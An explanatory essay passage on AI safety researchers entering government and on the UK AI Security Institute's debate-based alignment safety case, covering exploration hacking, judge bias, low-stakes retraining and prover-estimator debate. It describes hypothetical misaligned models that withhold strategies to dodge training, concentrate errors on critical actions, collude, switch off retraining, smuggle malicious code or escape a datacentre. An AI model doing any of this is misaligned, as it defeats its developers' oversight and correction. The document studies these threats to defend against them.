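He thought that many safety methods could work in principle, given enough time. But every existing method still had conceptual or experimental milestones to pass before anyone could rely on it, and researchers had made little progress on many problems they had known about for years. AI systems were improving much faster. If that continued, companies might build very powerful systems before anyone knew how to control them.

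Irving did not expect the companies to solve this by themselves. He believed most of their leaders and employees meant well, but that market forces constantly pushed them to put speed ahead of caution. Even laboratories that want to prioritise safety, he told Perrigo, who profiled him for TIME, "are not in a position where that's easy to do". A company loses much less ground if its rivals slow down with it than if it slows down alone. Irving thought governments could help arrange a joint slowdown, and that they could make better decisions if somebody showed them which safety problems remained unsolved.

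He also wrote that all areas of safety research were short of people, but that technical work close to policy was shorter still, especially of senior researchers. He therefore expected to have more effect at the institute than on a company's safety team. All but one of the many people he asked for advice thought the institute was the better choice. He also had a personal reason, because safety research inside a company can speed up AI development as well as make it safer, and he had found this trade-off uncomfortable even though he thought the benefits often outweighed the risk.

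For this argument to work, ministers have to want the evidence and be willing to act on it, and companies have to let the institute examine their models. In 2024 the companies gave access under voluntary commitments. Irving told Perrigo that pressure to cooperate had worked on many of them so far, and a future government could turn the institute into something more like a regulator. Irving also credited the institute with a central role in securing commitments at Bletchley and at a second summit in Seoul, but those were not binding either.

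The assumption that governments stand outside the race is harder to defend. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth set out the government's view that AI was a huge economic opportunity for the UK and that premature regulation could damage innovation. Ministers who want a large AI industry have reasons not to slow companies down, particularly if they think other countries will carry on. The UK also has limited power over the leading AI companies, most of which are American. These objections weaken Irving's case for coordination more than his case for informing governments, because clear evidence about unsolved problems may be useful even if ministers do little with it at first.

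He argued that one more senior researcher would do more good near policy, not that theory would be safer in government, and he added that it would be bad if everyone in technical safety made the same move. He still called direct technical work critically important, but described his new job as technical work motivated by policy. His move is therefore weak evidence that theorists went to government to protect long-term research.

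### Christiano's appointment and the objections to it

Christiano advised the British government before he worked for the US government. The Frontier AI Taskforce named him to its advisory board in September 2023, alongside the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He also sat on the panel that commented on the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit.

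In March 2024, before the US government had announced Paul Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out by evidence and reasoning how to do the most good, and longtermism is the view that humanity's long-term future should take priority. One source alleged that officials had rushed him through hiring and kept it quiet, and the appointment was said to have come directly from Raimondo.

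VentureBeat's sourcing was thin. It relied on "at least two" anonymous people with direct knowledge, without saying whether they worked at NIST. It didn't say how many people had threatened to resign, quoted no letter, and had not yet heard back from Raimondo, Christiano or the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly. Anonymity is understandable when employees fear for their jobs, but the account is equally consistent with a broad revolt or with two unhappy people. The following month Ars Technica, in a report reproduced in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, called the VentureBeat article controversial, referred to staff opposition as "rumors", and named nobody who had resigned. It's reasonable to believe that somebody objected, but there isn't enough evidence here to call it a revolt.

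Critics complained that Christiano's warnings about AI were speculation, which had no place in an agency devoted to measurement. On a podcast in 2023, he had put the chance of an AI takeover that kills people at 10–20%, and the overall chance of "doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level at perhaps 50%. Ars Technica's opening summary mentioned only a 50% chance that AI development could end in doom, although the article later quoted him directly, including his "maybe" and the reference to human-level systems.

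Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for tasks in the executive order such as assessing chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But he understood why NIST's scientists might be apprehensive. They were used to careful, well-grounded measurement, and the institute was asking them to help evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models. He thought Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it drove out some of NIST's best scientists.

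Kaushik defended Christiano as someone who could carry out tests the government had already ordered. The same critics would have been harder to persuade if he had presented Christiano as a theorist of debate or amplification. Those methods are meant for systems more capable than any that existed in 2024, so NIST's scientists would have had even less to measure.

The Commerce Department announced the appointment on 16 April. According to NIST, Christiano would design and conduct tests of frontier models, focusing on capabilities of national-security concern. He would also contribute guidance on how to run such tests and on measures to reduce the risks from these models. Christiano describes his role there as technical lead. He had relevant experience, because at ARC he had started a project to evaluate frontier models, which later became the independent nonprofit METR. The announcement mentioned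 theoretical research only when it described ARC's purpose. (Christiano has since gone back to run ARC as its executive director.)

He does not appear to have published an account of his reasons comparable to Irving's. His earlier view that AI companies would need outside pressure is consistent with a move to government, but it doesn't show why he moved.

### How much theory the jobs included

Both appointments put a founder of debate in a senior technical post, but they differed in how far officials had decided in advance what the person would do.

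| | Irving in London | Christiano in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Research director, later chief scientist | Head of AI safety |
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, part of the Commerce Department |
| Duties at the start | Largely for him to propose | Tests for capabilities of national-security concern, guidance on testing, and risk mitigation |
| The institute's wider research remit | Foundational safety research | Technical research, with an emphasis on testing and standards |
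| Debate or amplification among the duties | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

While deciding whether to join, Irving asked what he would work on, since other people were already covering evaluations. Someone replied, "What do you think?", and he wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard. Few employers give a researcher that much freedom. It left him room for theory, which his job title did not guarantee, but it depended on the goodwill of the people in that meeting because the institute's objectives did not mention theory.

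Most of the institute's work was still empirical. Hogarth had announced Irving's appointment in a report whose section "Effective empiricism" described tests for misuse, effects on society, autonomous behaviour and the strength of safeguards. He promised news of foundational research in the coming months, but said its purpose would be to develop more tools for measuring AI systems and their risks. By May the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and in its fourth report it called the capacity to assess risks empirically its core work. Irving nonetheless kept up with debate theory, and the June essay on obfuscated arguments came out about two months after he started.

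There is less evidence about Washington. Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Releases AI Safety Strategy, Announces Plan for Global Cooperation* (2024), a law firm's summary of the US institute's May 2024 strategy, describes plans to test advanced models, write evaluation guidelines, and carry out and coordinate technical research. The research plans were broad enough to include theory, but Christiano's published duties focused on other work, and the institute had little money. VentureBeat reported in March that NIST would receive up to $10 million to set up the institute, less than a tenth of what the UK had put into the Taskforce.

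Neither institute announced another senior appointee known for work on debate or amplification in this period. The closest was David Krueger, an alignment researcher at Cambridge who helped the Frontier AI Taskforce plan its research programme before the Bletchley summit. Hogarth reported in February 2024, when announcing Irving's arrival, that Krueger was returning to academia. Of the UK institute's other two research directors, Yarin Gal was a machine-learning professor at Oxford, and Chris Summerfield was a cognitive neuroscientist who came to lead work on AI's effects on society. Irving was a leading debate theorist, but the institute did not yet have a debate team. At the US institute, Christiano's fellow appointees in April included Adam Russell, who had done research on teams of people and AI systems, but NIST appointed him to shape the institute's strategy.

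### Safety cases before debate

By the time he wrote his essay, Irving was working mostly on safety cases for loss of control. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI*, published in August 2024, takes this definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. The institute proposed to sketch such arguments for AI models more advanced than any yet built.

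Developers could argue that a 2024 model was too weak to do serious harm. In November the AI Security Institute published a template for this kind of argument, which it called an inability argument. The template covers offensive cyber capabilities and relies mainly on test results. If a model fails at the tasks an attack would require, it probably cannot carry out the attack. The institute described the template as a proof of concept. A full safety case would also have to cover areas such as staff training and the developer's safety culture.

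An inability argument no longer works once a model is capable enough to pass the tests. The developer then has to show that the model won't use its abilities to cause harm, or that safeguards would stop it if it tried. Further capability tests can't show either. Scalable oversight is relevant to one possible argument, that people supervised the model well enough in training to make it honest.

In the August plan, the AI Security Institute named debate and amplification among methods that might help people supervise stronger models, but considered it unclear whether they would work for systems with superhuman abilities. Researchers can test these methods by "sandwiching", in which non-experts supervise a model on questions that experts can already answer. The institute considered such tests only approximate. Researchers can use the experts' answers to check whether the supervision worked,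 but nobody will have such answers for problems that no expert can solve.

The institute had similar doubts about asymptotic guarantees, proofs that training would produce the desired behaviour if it ran long enough to converge. Some researchers argued that only mathematical proof would make very capable systems safe enough. But most leading developers did not use such methods, and nobody knew whether they could be made to work for large models.

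Another part of the plan more closely resembles debate. Developers often hire a red team, a group that tries to break a system's safeguards. If the team fails, the safeguards may be strong, or the team may have been weak or had little reason to try. The AI Security Institute therefore wanted safety cases to include reasons to believe that the red team was capable and had the right incentives. Debate theorists face the same problem when a debater finds no flaw in its opponent's argument. The zero-sum payoff gives the debater a reason to look, but it may still be unable to find the flaw if the argument is obfuscated.

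The institute also wanted its sketches to be specific, even if that meant guessing at details. A sketch that relied on a red team, for example, would have to state where the model was running, what controls surrounded it and whether the team could keep refining its attacks. Readers can find flaws more easily in a detailed argument than in a general one. For debate, the equivalent details would include who judges, which questions the debaters face and how much harm a single wrong answer could do.

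In August the institute said it was working with two leading AI companies, with Redwood Research on controlling models that might resist their developers, with Apollo Research on evaluations that examine a model's internal workings, and with the Centre for the Governance of AI on types of evidence. None of these collaborations concerned debate. The first posts it advertised for the programme were for machine-learning researchers, who would work on the strategy, structure and details of safety cases. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues including Irving, later made a general case for the approach and set out open questions about putting it into practice.

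This work gave theory a practical use inside an institute that otherwise focused on testing. In a safety case, a proof about debate could support the claim that training rewards honesty. The developer would still need evidence that training had produced behaviour close enough to that in the proof, that the judges were reliable, and that the remaining errors would not be catastrophic.

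## The UK institute's safety case built on debate, 2025

In its August 2024 plan, the UK institute doubted that proofs about training could support a safety case for a large model. By April 2025 it had a new alignment team trying to write such a safety case, with debate as the training method. (In February the institute had become the AI Security Institute.)

Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving wrote the team's main paper. Buhl also worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Pfau was also at New York University. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and Pfau helped found in 2026, lists Alex Holness-Tofts as another member of the team. Jonah Brown-Cohen, who had worked with Irving on doubly-efficient debate, led the work on a new debate protocol from Google DeepMind.

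In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) described the practice the team wanted to improve on. Developers train a model on tasks whose answers they can check, use it on tasks whose answers they can't, and hope the good behaviour carries over.

### Finding the gaps first

The agenda that UK AISI's alignment team published on 7 May 2025 starts from the view that no known technique, including debate, will reliably keep AI systems under control once they pass human-level general ability. The team wrote out the safety case a developer would need if debate worked, marked every step that lacked evidence, and tried to restate each gap as a problem that people outside alignment research could understand and work on.

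The team thought that without a written safety case, researchers drift towards problems that are elegant or easy to test, because nobody can easily see which ones matter most to the whole argument. Writing the argument down also lets many people work on different parts of it at once. The team estimated that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment without running out of existing problems.

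| What the safety case lacks | A problem the team posed | Who might work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance that training tries the good strategies | Find the inputs on which a model would behave differently | Learning theorists and people who study the insides of models |
| Judges who are right often enough | Design a debate that still works if people are wrong about an unknown small share of questions | Complexity theorists and cognitive scientists |
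| Arguments that survive small errors in probabilities | Turn a fragile chain of reasoning into a robust one | Complexity theorists |
| Protection against harmful choices among correct answers | Design a game that stops a model from favouring them | Game theorists |

One reader of the agenda did not expect debate to succeed but was glad that the team had still found problems worth solving. The person who replied agreed that it was important for some results to be useful without debate.

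*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment researchers write safety cases to justify a finished system, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch, which the team used to plan research long before anyone could build the system it describes. But the sketch takes one design as given and examines only one of the three ways it lists that the design could cause serious harm.

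### The system in the sketch

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman language model for its own AI research. One copy of the model advises the staff and cannot run code. Another works as an agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. The company sends the agent a question, such as how a program that operates a computer should store its context, and lets it work for perhaps 12 hours. The agent then sends back something like a research paper that might have taken a person one or two weeks to produce. The company then resets the datacentre.

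The sketch covers only the agent. (The adviser would need its own safety case, because it could manipulate or blackmail the staff.) Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so a sincere mistake counts against the agent as much as a lie. To show that the agent is safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has made the system good at the debate game.
2. A system that is good at the game gives correct answers, except in a small share of cases.
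3. That share stays small while the company uses the system.
4. The remaining errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues described this as the first detailed sketch of a safety case for alignment, and the first to rest mainly on theory about training instead of test results. They did not think anyone could make the argument convincingly with 2025 techniques.

### Becoming good at the game

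The first claim is that training has come close to a global equilibrium, in which neither debater could raise its expected score by switching to any other strategy. Training improves the debaters in small steps, so it may instead stop at a local equilibrium, where no small change helps but a very different strategy would do better.

The company would need a proof that debaters with realistic computing power can play the equilibrium. It would also need evidence that training has settled, such as scores that have almost stopped improving and outputs that look reasonable. The hardest part is showing that training has settled on the right equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues note that algorithms can quickly solve games in which one player commits to a strategy first and all the positions fit in a table. They call this weak evidence, since debates in ordinary language don't fit in a table.

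The main worry in the safety case is exploration hacking. A model learns only from strategies it tries. Suppose a debater knows a decisive counterargument but uses it in only one debate out of a billion. In a million training debates, the chance that it appears even once is about one in a thousand, so training will almost certainly never reward it. A model that wanted to hide the counterargument from people could deliberately withhold it in this way.

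To rule this out, the company needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters have not passed up strategies that would have scored much better. Nobody knows how to get one. One idea is to freeze Alice's strategy and keep training Bob. If Alice's score doesn't fall much, she was probably not holding back. This test is less reliable if both debaters are copies of one model, since Bob may hold back for the same reason as Alice. Another idea is to take many answers from a trusted model, pick the best, and use the improvement to estimate how well the untrusted model should do after more training. The team expected a robust guarantee to also require new ways of looking inside models. It hoped singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, might show from a model's internal structure whether some extra training data would sharply change its score.

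Several readers of the forum version, which UK AISI posted the day after the agenda, objected to this part of the sketch. One argued that a complete solution to exploration hacking would contain most of the alignment problem. An AI system might, for example, know a random 20-letter password that people could check but that trial and error wouldn't find, because there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities. A guarantee that covered such cases would have to ensure that the system reveals anything it knows that people could verify, which seemed to the reader about as hard as aligning the system. The reader also expected debaters to keep improving with further training, so the company could never tell when they had become good enough.

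The sketch's defence is that looking for missed reward is better defined than looking for a model's hidden intentions, because researchers can measure the score. In a reply under the agenda, a team member said that exploration hacking might be a larger part of the alignment problem than they had thought, and found this encouraging because it might be tractable. The password example is a good argument against expecting a universal guarantee. It is a weaker objection to the sketch, whose system is only slightly superhuman, and the same reader thought that handling some cases at some levels of ability was very doable.

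Another reader worried that the two debaters would cooperate to deceive the judge. One author replied that a debater gives up reward if it hides a flaw in its opponent's argument, so an exploration guarantee would be evidence against such cooperation. The author admitted that the sketch hardly covers collusion between the debaters and the judge model, but thought that the judge could be a much weaker model and so perhaps incapable of colluding.

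### From good play to correct answers

The second claim is that a system near equilibrium is wrong in at most a small share of cases. The company can't check this against known answers, because it wants to use the system on questions that have none. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with a hypothetical process, *M*, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge decide each line. Running *M* would take far too much computation. Debate explores only one line and uses its result to represent all the others.

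In a forum comment, Irving separated the question of whether every process close to *M* would be safe from the question of whether training by debate produces such a process. If people are systematically biased, some processes close to *M* would be unsafe, so showing that debate produces one close to *M* would not be enough to show that it is safe.

An obfuscated argument contains a false step that neither debater can find. *M* would reach that step because it expands every one, so debate would not reproduce *M* if obfuscated arguments could win. The company would need a proof that this can't happen. Buhl and colleagues hoped to get one from prover-estimator debate, a protocol still unpublished in May 2025, in which one player breaks a claim into subclaims and the other assigns each a probability. The protocol assumes stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of subclaims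 change the main result only slightly. They had no evidence for stability and left the space for that evidence blank. Where stability fails, the protocol returns no answer, which is safe but useless. This could happen often, since they expected most practical reasoning to have at least one unstable point. For example, a debate may begin by spelling out what a vague question means, and a mistake there ruins everything that follows.

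*M* could also be wrong. It would miss true answers that people know from experience but can't justify step by step. It might also accept false ones that rely on using a word in two senses. The OpenAI experiments had closed this loophole with cross-examination, which the new protocol did not include.

One reader doubted that two superhuman debaters would explain subtle truths to a judge when they could compete to manipulate the judge instead. An author was also unsure and wanted experiments, but thought that splitting arguments into parts would favour honesty, because a debater can lose on a single inconsistency. Another reader asked why the company would need debate if it could rely on good human judgement. The reply was that debate extends that judgement to more questions, because the debaters find the flaws and narrow the dispute to one small part.

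### Judges who are consistently wrong

Random mistakes by judges should average out over many training debates, but mistakes that nearly all judges make will not. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues likewise warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight. The company could hold trial debates about mathematics, where it knows the answers, and count how often the judges go wrong. But judges who do well on mathematics may do badly on questions without clear answers, and nobody knows what error rate would be low enough. A model would stand in for the judges most of the time, so the company would also have to show that the model imitates them faithfully. UK AISI later asked cognitive scientists questions about human judgement, including how to weight judges' responses.

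In UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Hilton and Irving proposed a form of debate that could tolerate some of these errors. They assume that people are wrong about at most a share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Before the debate, Bob picks a set of questions no larger than that share. Whenever a human judge answers one of these questions during the debate, Bob may replace the answer with any he likes.

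If there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, Bob can overrule the judge on any 100 of them. Alice wins only if her argument survives whichever 100 he picks, so a winning argument would also survive if people really were wrong about 100 questions. The result holds for players with unlimited computing power, but Hilton and Irving were less sure what would happen with realistic players.

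Nobody could write out Bob's whole list for a realistic range of questions, so the post uses saved copies, as in cross-examination. The system stores a copy of Bob, named Cliff, and asks it about each question separately, resetting it every time. The system also tests Cliff on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many.

The choice of sample matters because the questions in a debate differ from those people normally meet. People may be wrong about 1% of normal questions, but if training teaches the debaters to steer every argument to that 1%, the judges could be wrong every time. The company can see which questions its trained debaters ask, but it would still have to assume that people answer them well.

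A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the true answers, and gave an example of how much power the rule gives Bob. In the example, the judge is a machine that correctly determines whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can overrule the machine's answers to all of them. Alice can then win only if she can prove her case without the machine. The same could happen in any debate that depends on a few specialised judgements.

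The person who answered the question about measurement said that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Otherwise, the company could raise ε until the debates stop being useful, then lower it a little. They admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". The company would learn how much human error its debates can allow for, but not how much there is.

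A reader commenting on the sketch itself raised the related worry that debaters might push judges into unfamiliar territory, especially philosophy, where people think slowly and often accept bad arguments. Irving broadly agreed. He wrote that the protocol won't be competitive if people need AI advice mostly on questions far from anything they can judge. A later reply in the thread was more hopeful and drew an analogy with Newtonian physics, where physicists noticed that the theory broke down in places long before they had a better one. Debaters might similarly be able to show that human judgement can't settle a question, even if they can't convey the answer. People would then have to do without the AI's answer to that question.

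### One error in a thousand

The first two claims together make up an asymptotic guarantee, the kind of proof about training that the institute had doubted in 2024. The proof assumes enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network size, so the company needs separate evidence that its own training got close enough to that ideal. Pfau presented this as a middle way between testing, which can't cover every case in advance, and proving that a particular model never does anything unsafe, which seemed too hard.

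The guarantee has a weak point even if everything else works. Guarantees from learning theory usually take the form of a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε here is the share of the system's own outputs that are wrong. They treat these errors as random, but a capable model might be able to control which outputs are wrong.

An agent with an error rate of ε = 0.001 that performs a million actions gets 1,000 of them wrong. Suppose that 100 of the million actions are critical, such as checking the security of the datacentre. If the errors fall at random, there is about a 90% chance that the agent gets all 100 right, and if it gets one wrong, the others are probably still sound. An agent that chooses its errors can get all 100 wrong and still make only 1,000 errors in total. The success rate is 99.9% in both cases, so the company can't tell them apart by measuring it.

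A smaller ε leaves the model fewer errors, but even at ε = 0.0001 it has 100 left, which is enough to cover every critical action.

### Why training continues during use

A model that behaves well in training may behave differently afterwards, either because it meets unfamiliar tasks or because it was pretending so that training would not change it. The third claim is that neither problem would raise the error rate much, because training never stops in the sketch. The company holds debates about the agent's every answer and action, for example about whether an action was the right next step, and regularly retrains the model with the original rewards.

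The argument for this claim is simple, but the company would need evidence that it retrains the model often enough, updates every copy, and prevents the agent from switching the retraining off.

Retraining corrects a fault only after the model has acted on it. The sketch therefore requires a low-stakes setting, which Christiano defined in 2021 as one where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let ρ be the most harm a single decision can do, and *k* the number of decisions before the next retraining. The stakes are low if ρ*k* is small compared with everything that could be lost.

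Over *T* decisions, the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system is then at most some constant multiple of

ρ*k*√*T* + ρε*T*.

The first term is the loss incurred while learning from mistakes, and the second is the loss from errors that training never removes. With *k* = 10, ε = 0.001, the constant ignored and loss measured in units of ρ, a million decisions produce a loss of 10,000 units from learning and 1,000 from the remaining errors. Ten billion decisions produce a loss of 1 million units from learning and 10 million from the remaining errors. The average loss from learning falls from 0.01 units per decision to 0.0001, while the average loss from the remaining errors stays at 0.001 however long training continues.

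This formula assumes every error does the maximum harm, so it allows for a model that chooses its errors. But ρ has to account for what the model has already done. Opening a network connection may be harmless alone but disastrous if the model has spent the previous week preparing to escape. In a high-stakes setting, ρ is so large that even one error is too many, and the formula gives no assurance of safety.

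### How many bad actions sabotage takes

The fourth claim is that the company's set-up is low-stakes. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is the worst possible, as if the model were a highly competent saboteur. Such a model could write false research papers, smuggle malicious code out with them, or escape from the datacentre. The sketch examines only the case of false papers in detail.

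According to the safety case, sabotaging a paper takes some minimum number of bad actions, *Z*, and the agent can't get away with that many in one run. If a run has 10,000 actions and the error rate, ε, is 0.001, the agent can make about 10 errors, which is too few if *Z* is 50. Over 100 runs, however, it would make about 1,000 errors, 20 times as many as it needs if it can carry a plan from one run to the next. The company resets the datacentre to prevent this. Even that may not be enough, because copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating, by reasoning in the same way.

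A limit on the average error rate would also allow a model to save its errors for an important run. The model could behave perfectly in 99 runs and make all 1,000 errors in the most important one, and its average over the million actions would still be 0.001. The company therefore needs a limit that holds for each run. Nobody has estimated *Z* either. The sketch leaves that to future studies of how sabotage might work, and notes that *Z* could fall as continued training makes the agent more capable.

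One reader expected the system to persuade people to let it out of the datacentre. An author agreed that the fourth claim was the weakest part of the sketch, and said the team had spent less time on that claim because they eventually wanted to cover high-stakes settings, which would look quite different. The author also thought the sketch should have put more emphasis on the possibility that the set-up would break down, either through persuasion or because the agent interfered with its own training, but expected a period in which other safeguards could deal with such attempts while debate caught subtler sabotage.

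Buhl and colleagues had two ideas for high-stakes settings, though they were "far from confident" in them. First, the company could hold debates about many possible actions before the agent takes any of them. Second, if researchers learned to find the inputs that make a model misbehave, they could train it on those inputs before they came up in use.

They defended the low-stakes case on the grounds that early AI systems might do essential alignment research in such a setting before anyone built more dangerous ones. A year later, three of the four authors were more worried about that plan. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI research agents could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even without trying to sabotage anything. Much alignment research has no clear standard of success, and human judgement about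 it is systematically flawed. They add that training tends to leave the errors reviewers are least likely to catch, and that models with shared weights and data may make the same errors.

This matters for the last check in the sketch, in which the company runs several debates on each finished paper and uses the paper only if it passes them all. Three debates that each miss one false paper in ten would together miss only one in a thousand if their misses were independent, but still one in ten if they all missed the same papers. The 2026 paper warns that debate may not work for this kind of research because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

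### Correct answers that do harm

Even if the error rate were zero, a misaligned model could choose correct answers that served its own purposes, because a request to write a program or suggest an experiment usually has many correct answers. It might give sound advice about every experiment but never mention one line of research, or write working code that would be easy to attack later. A debate about whether each answer is correct would not reveal this.

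*Unexploitable search*, a post by the alignment team from May 2025, proposes to make the model choose among good answers at random, so that it can't favour a hidden goal. Existing methods can reward variety, but a model can satisfy them by changing details that don't matter, such as the names of variables in a program. The team proposed a game instead:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some outputs "evil".
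2. Alice produces an output without seeing the test.
3. If the test doesn't label her output evil, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a similar output that scores about as well and passes the test.

Bob can exploit any pattern in Alice's choices, so with unlimited computing power her best strategy is to choose at random, with equal probability, among all the high-scoring outputs. The team assumes that every harmful output has a harmless one close to it with a similar score, such as the same program without the security hole. Under that assumption, at least half of Alice's outputs are harmless. That is a weak result for a single output, but more useful against a plan that takes many steps. A plan that needed ten harmful choices in a row would succeed about once in 1,024 attempts if the choices were independent.

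To make the game practical, the team suggested limiting Bob to tests that a short written prompt can describe. Alice would then have to vary the features people care about but could ignore the variable names. Nobody had shown that the game still works for players with limited computing power.

One commenter argued that the game could make a safe model worse. If Bob may use a test for harmful outputs, he can also use its opposite and label every harmless output evil. An Alice who would otherwise always behave well would then have to produce harmful outputs half the time to avoid losing. A respondent replied that most of the tests available to Bob have nothing to do with safety, so a harmless Alice would mostly have to vary harmless features, while a scheming Alice would struggle to pursue the same hidden goal across many tasks. But the respondent doubted that the game could make harmful outputs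 rare enough for high-stakes settings.

The commenter preferred to penalise the model for straying from what a person would have written. This directly discourages strange outputs, but the team member replied that it would keep the model near human ability and require a steady supply of human work. Neither had compared the two methods experimentally. The team member suggested testing the game by training a model to write code with security holes, then training it on the game and checking whether the number of holes fell back to its usual level.

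## Prover-estimator debate, 2025

The safety case needed a proof that obfuscated arguments cannot win a debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, supplied part of that proof in June 2025, a month after the sketch came out. In earlier versions of debate, Bob had to find the flaw in Alice's argument, but here he only has to estimate how likely each part of it is to be true. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong, and in which direction. If neither of them can find the flaw, Bob wins.

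Code review poses the same difficulty. Suppose a programmer puts all the logic of a large change in one function. An experienced reviewer can be fairly sure it contains bugs without knowing where they are. Under the older rules, the reviewer would lose for failing to point to one. In a prover-estimator debate, the reviewer can give a low probability to the claim that the function works, and the programmer has to supply enough tests to make the claim likely.

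### How a debate runs

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice opens by answering the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw then comes out "yes" with that probability, and Alice gets a small starting reward if it matches her answer. A fixed number of rounds follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high.
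2. She splits the claim into subclaims. A fixed rule works out the answer to the claim from the answers to the subclaims.
3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability, which can depend on the answers to the subclaims before it.
4. A random draw picks answers to the subclaims according to Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns them into an answer to the claim.
5. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
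6. She picks the subclaim that she thinks Bob has priced most wrongly, and the next round is about that subclaim.

After the last split, a human judge evaluates the remaining claim directly. The judge sees the relevant piece of Alice's proof, which comes from a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate. This stops Alice from adapting the proof to whichever part is in dispute.

With *d* rounds of splitting, numbered from *d* down to 1, Alice's total payoff is

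*R* = *r*^(*d*+1)·*s* + Σ *r*^*k*·*a*ₖ·(*m*ₖ − *p*ₖ) + *a*₀·(*h* − *p*₀),

where the sum runs over the rounds *k*. Here *s* is 1 if the opening draw matched Alice's answer and 0 if it did not. In each round, *p*ₖ is Bob's probability for the claim, *m*ₖ is the answer that came out of the draw (1 for yes, 0 for no), and *a*ₖ is Alice's prediction (1 for too low, 0 for about right, −1 for too high). The last term has the same form, with the judge's answer *h* in place of the draw. Bob's payoff is −*R*.

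The number *r* lies between 0 and 1, so later rounds count for more. With *r* = 1/4 and three rounds, the starting reward is 1/256, the rounds have weights of 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the judge's answer has a weight of 1. Suppose Bob puts a claim at 30%, but his estimates for its subclaims imply 70%. If Alice said 30% was too low, she gains on average 0.4 times that round's weight.

### A hundred steps, one of them wrong

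Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps and its conclusion depends on every one being right. Exactly one is wrong, and neither player can tell which. Bob can give each step a probability of 0.99. If he treats the steps as independent, the conclusion's probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which gives him good reason to doubt it without finding the error.

Alice now has to pick a step and bet that Bob's estimate for it is too low or too high. If she bets that 0.99 is too low, she gains 0.01 when the step is right, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 when it is wrong. On average, she gains nothing from either bet. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to guess which step was wrong and would have lost 99 times in 100.

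Bob knows that exactly one step is wrong, so treating the steps as independent is only a shortcut. If he had given the conclusion a probability of 0, independent estimates would imply 0.37, and Alice could gain from the difference. He can avoid this by letting his estimate for each step depend on the answers before it. He spreads the single error evenly over the 100 steps, so that each is right with probability 0.99 overall but they are never all right together. The conclusion then gets 0, which matches his opening estimate.

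Bob can use the same estimates against a sound argument. If all 100 steps are right, each estimate of 0.99 is off by only 0.01. But correcting them all to 1 raises the conclusion's probability from 0.37 to 1 if the steps are independent, and from 0 to 1 if Bob claims one of them must be wrong. Whether he can gain from this depends on *r*. The table gives Alice's average payoff, with one round of splitting, when she says the conclusion is true.

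| Alice's argument | Bob's estimates | Payoff if *r* = 1/4 | Payoff if *r* = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps right | 1 for the conclusion and for each step | 0.0625 | 0.0001 |
| All 100 steps right | 0 for the conclusion, 0.99 for each step | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One wrong step that nobody can find | 0 for the conclusion, 0.99 for each step | 0 | 0 |

With *r* = 1/4, Bob gains by misleading, because he cuts an honest Alice's payoff from 0.0625 to 0.01. With *r* = 1/100, the same estimates raise her payoff from 0.0001 to 0.01, so he does better by telling the truth. But the reward for an honest argument is then tiny. The outcome of a bet against an estimated probability of 0.99 varies by about 0.1 from one debate to the next, so it would take roughly a million debates to distinguish a difference of 0.0001 from chance. A judge could check all 100 steps with far less work.

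### How much error an argument can absorb

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the stability of an argument with a number ρ. If Bob's estimate for each subclaim is within ε of the truth, the probability these estimates imply for the main claim must be within ρε of the truth.

The 2025 theorem required ρ = 1/2. In the hundred-step argument, ε is about 0.01, so the conclusion is allowed to move by at most about 0.005. With independent estimates it moves by 0.63, more than a hundred times that limit.

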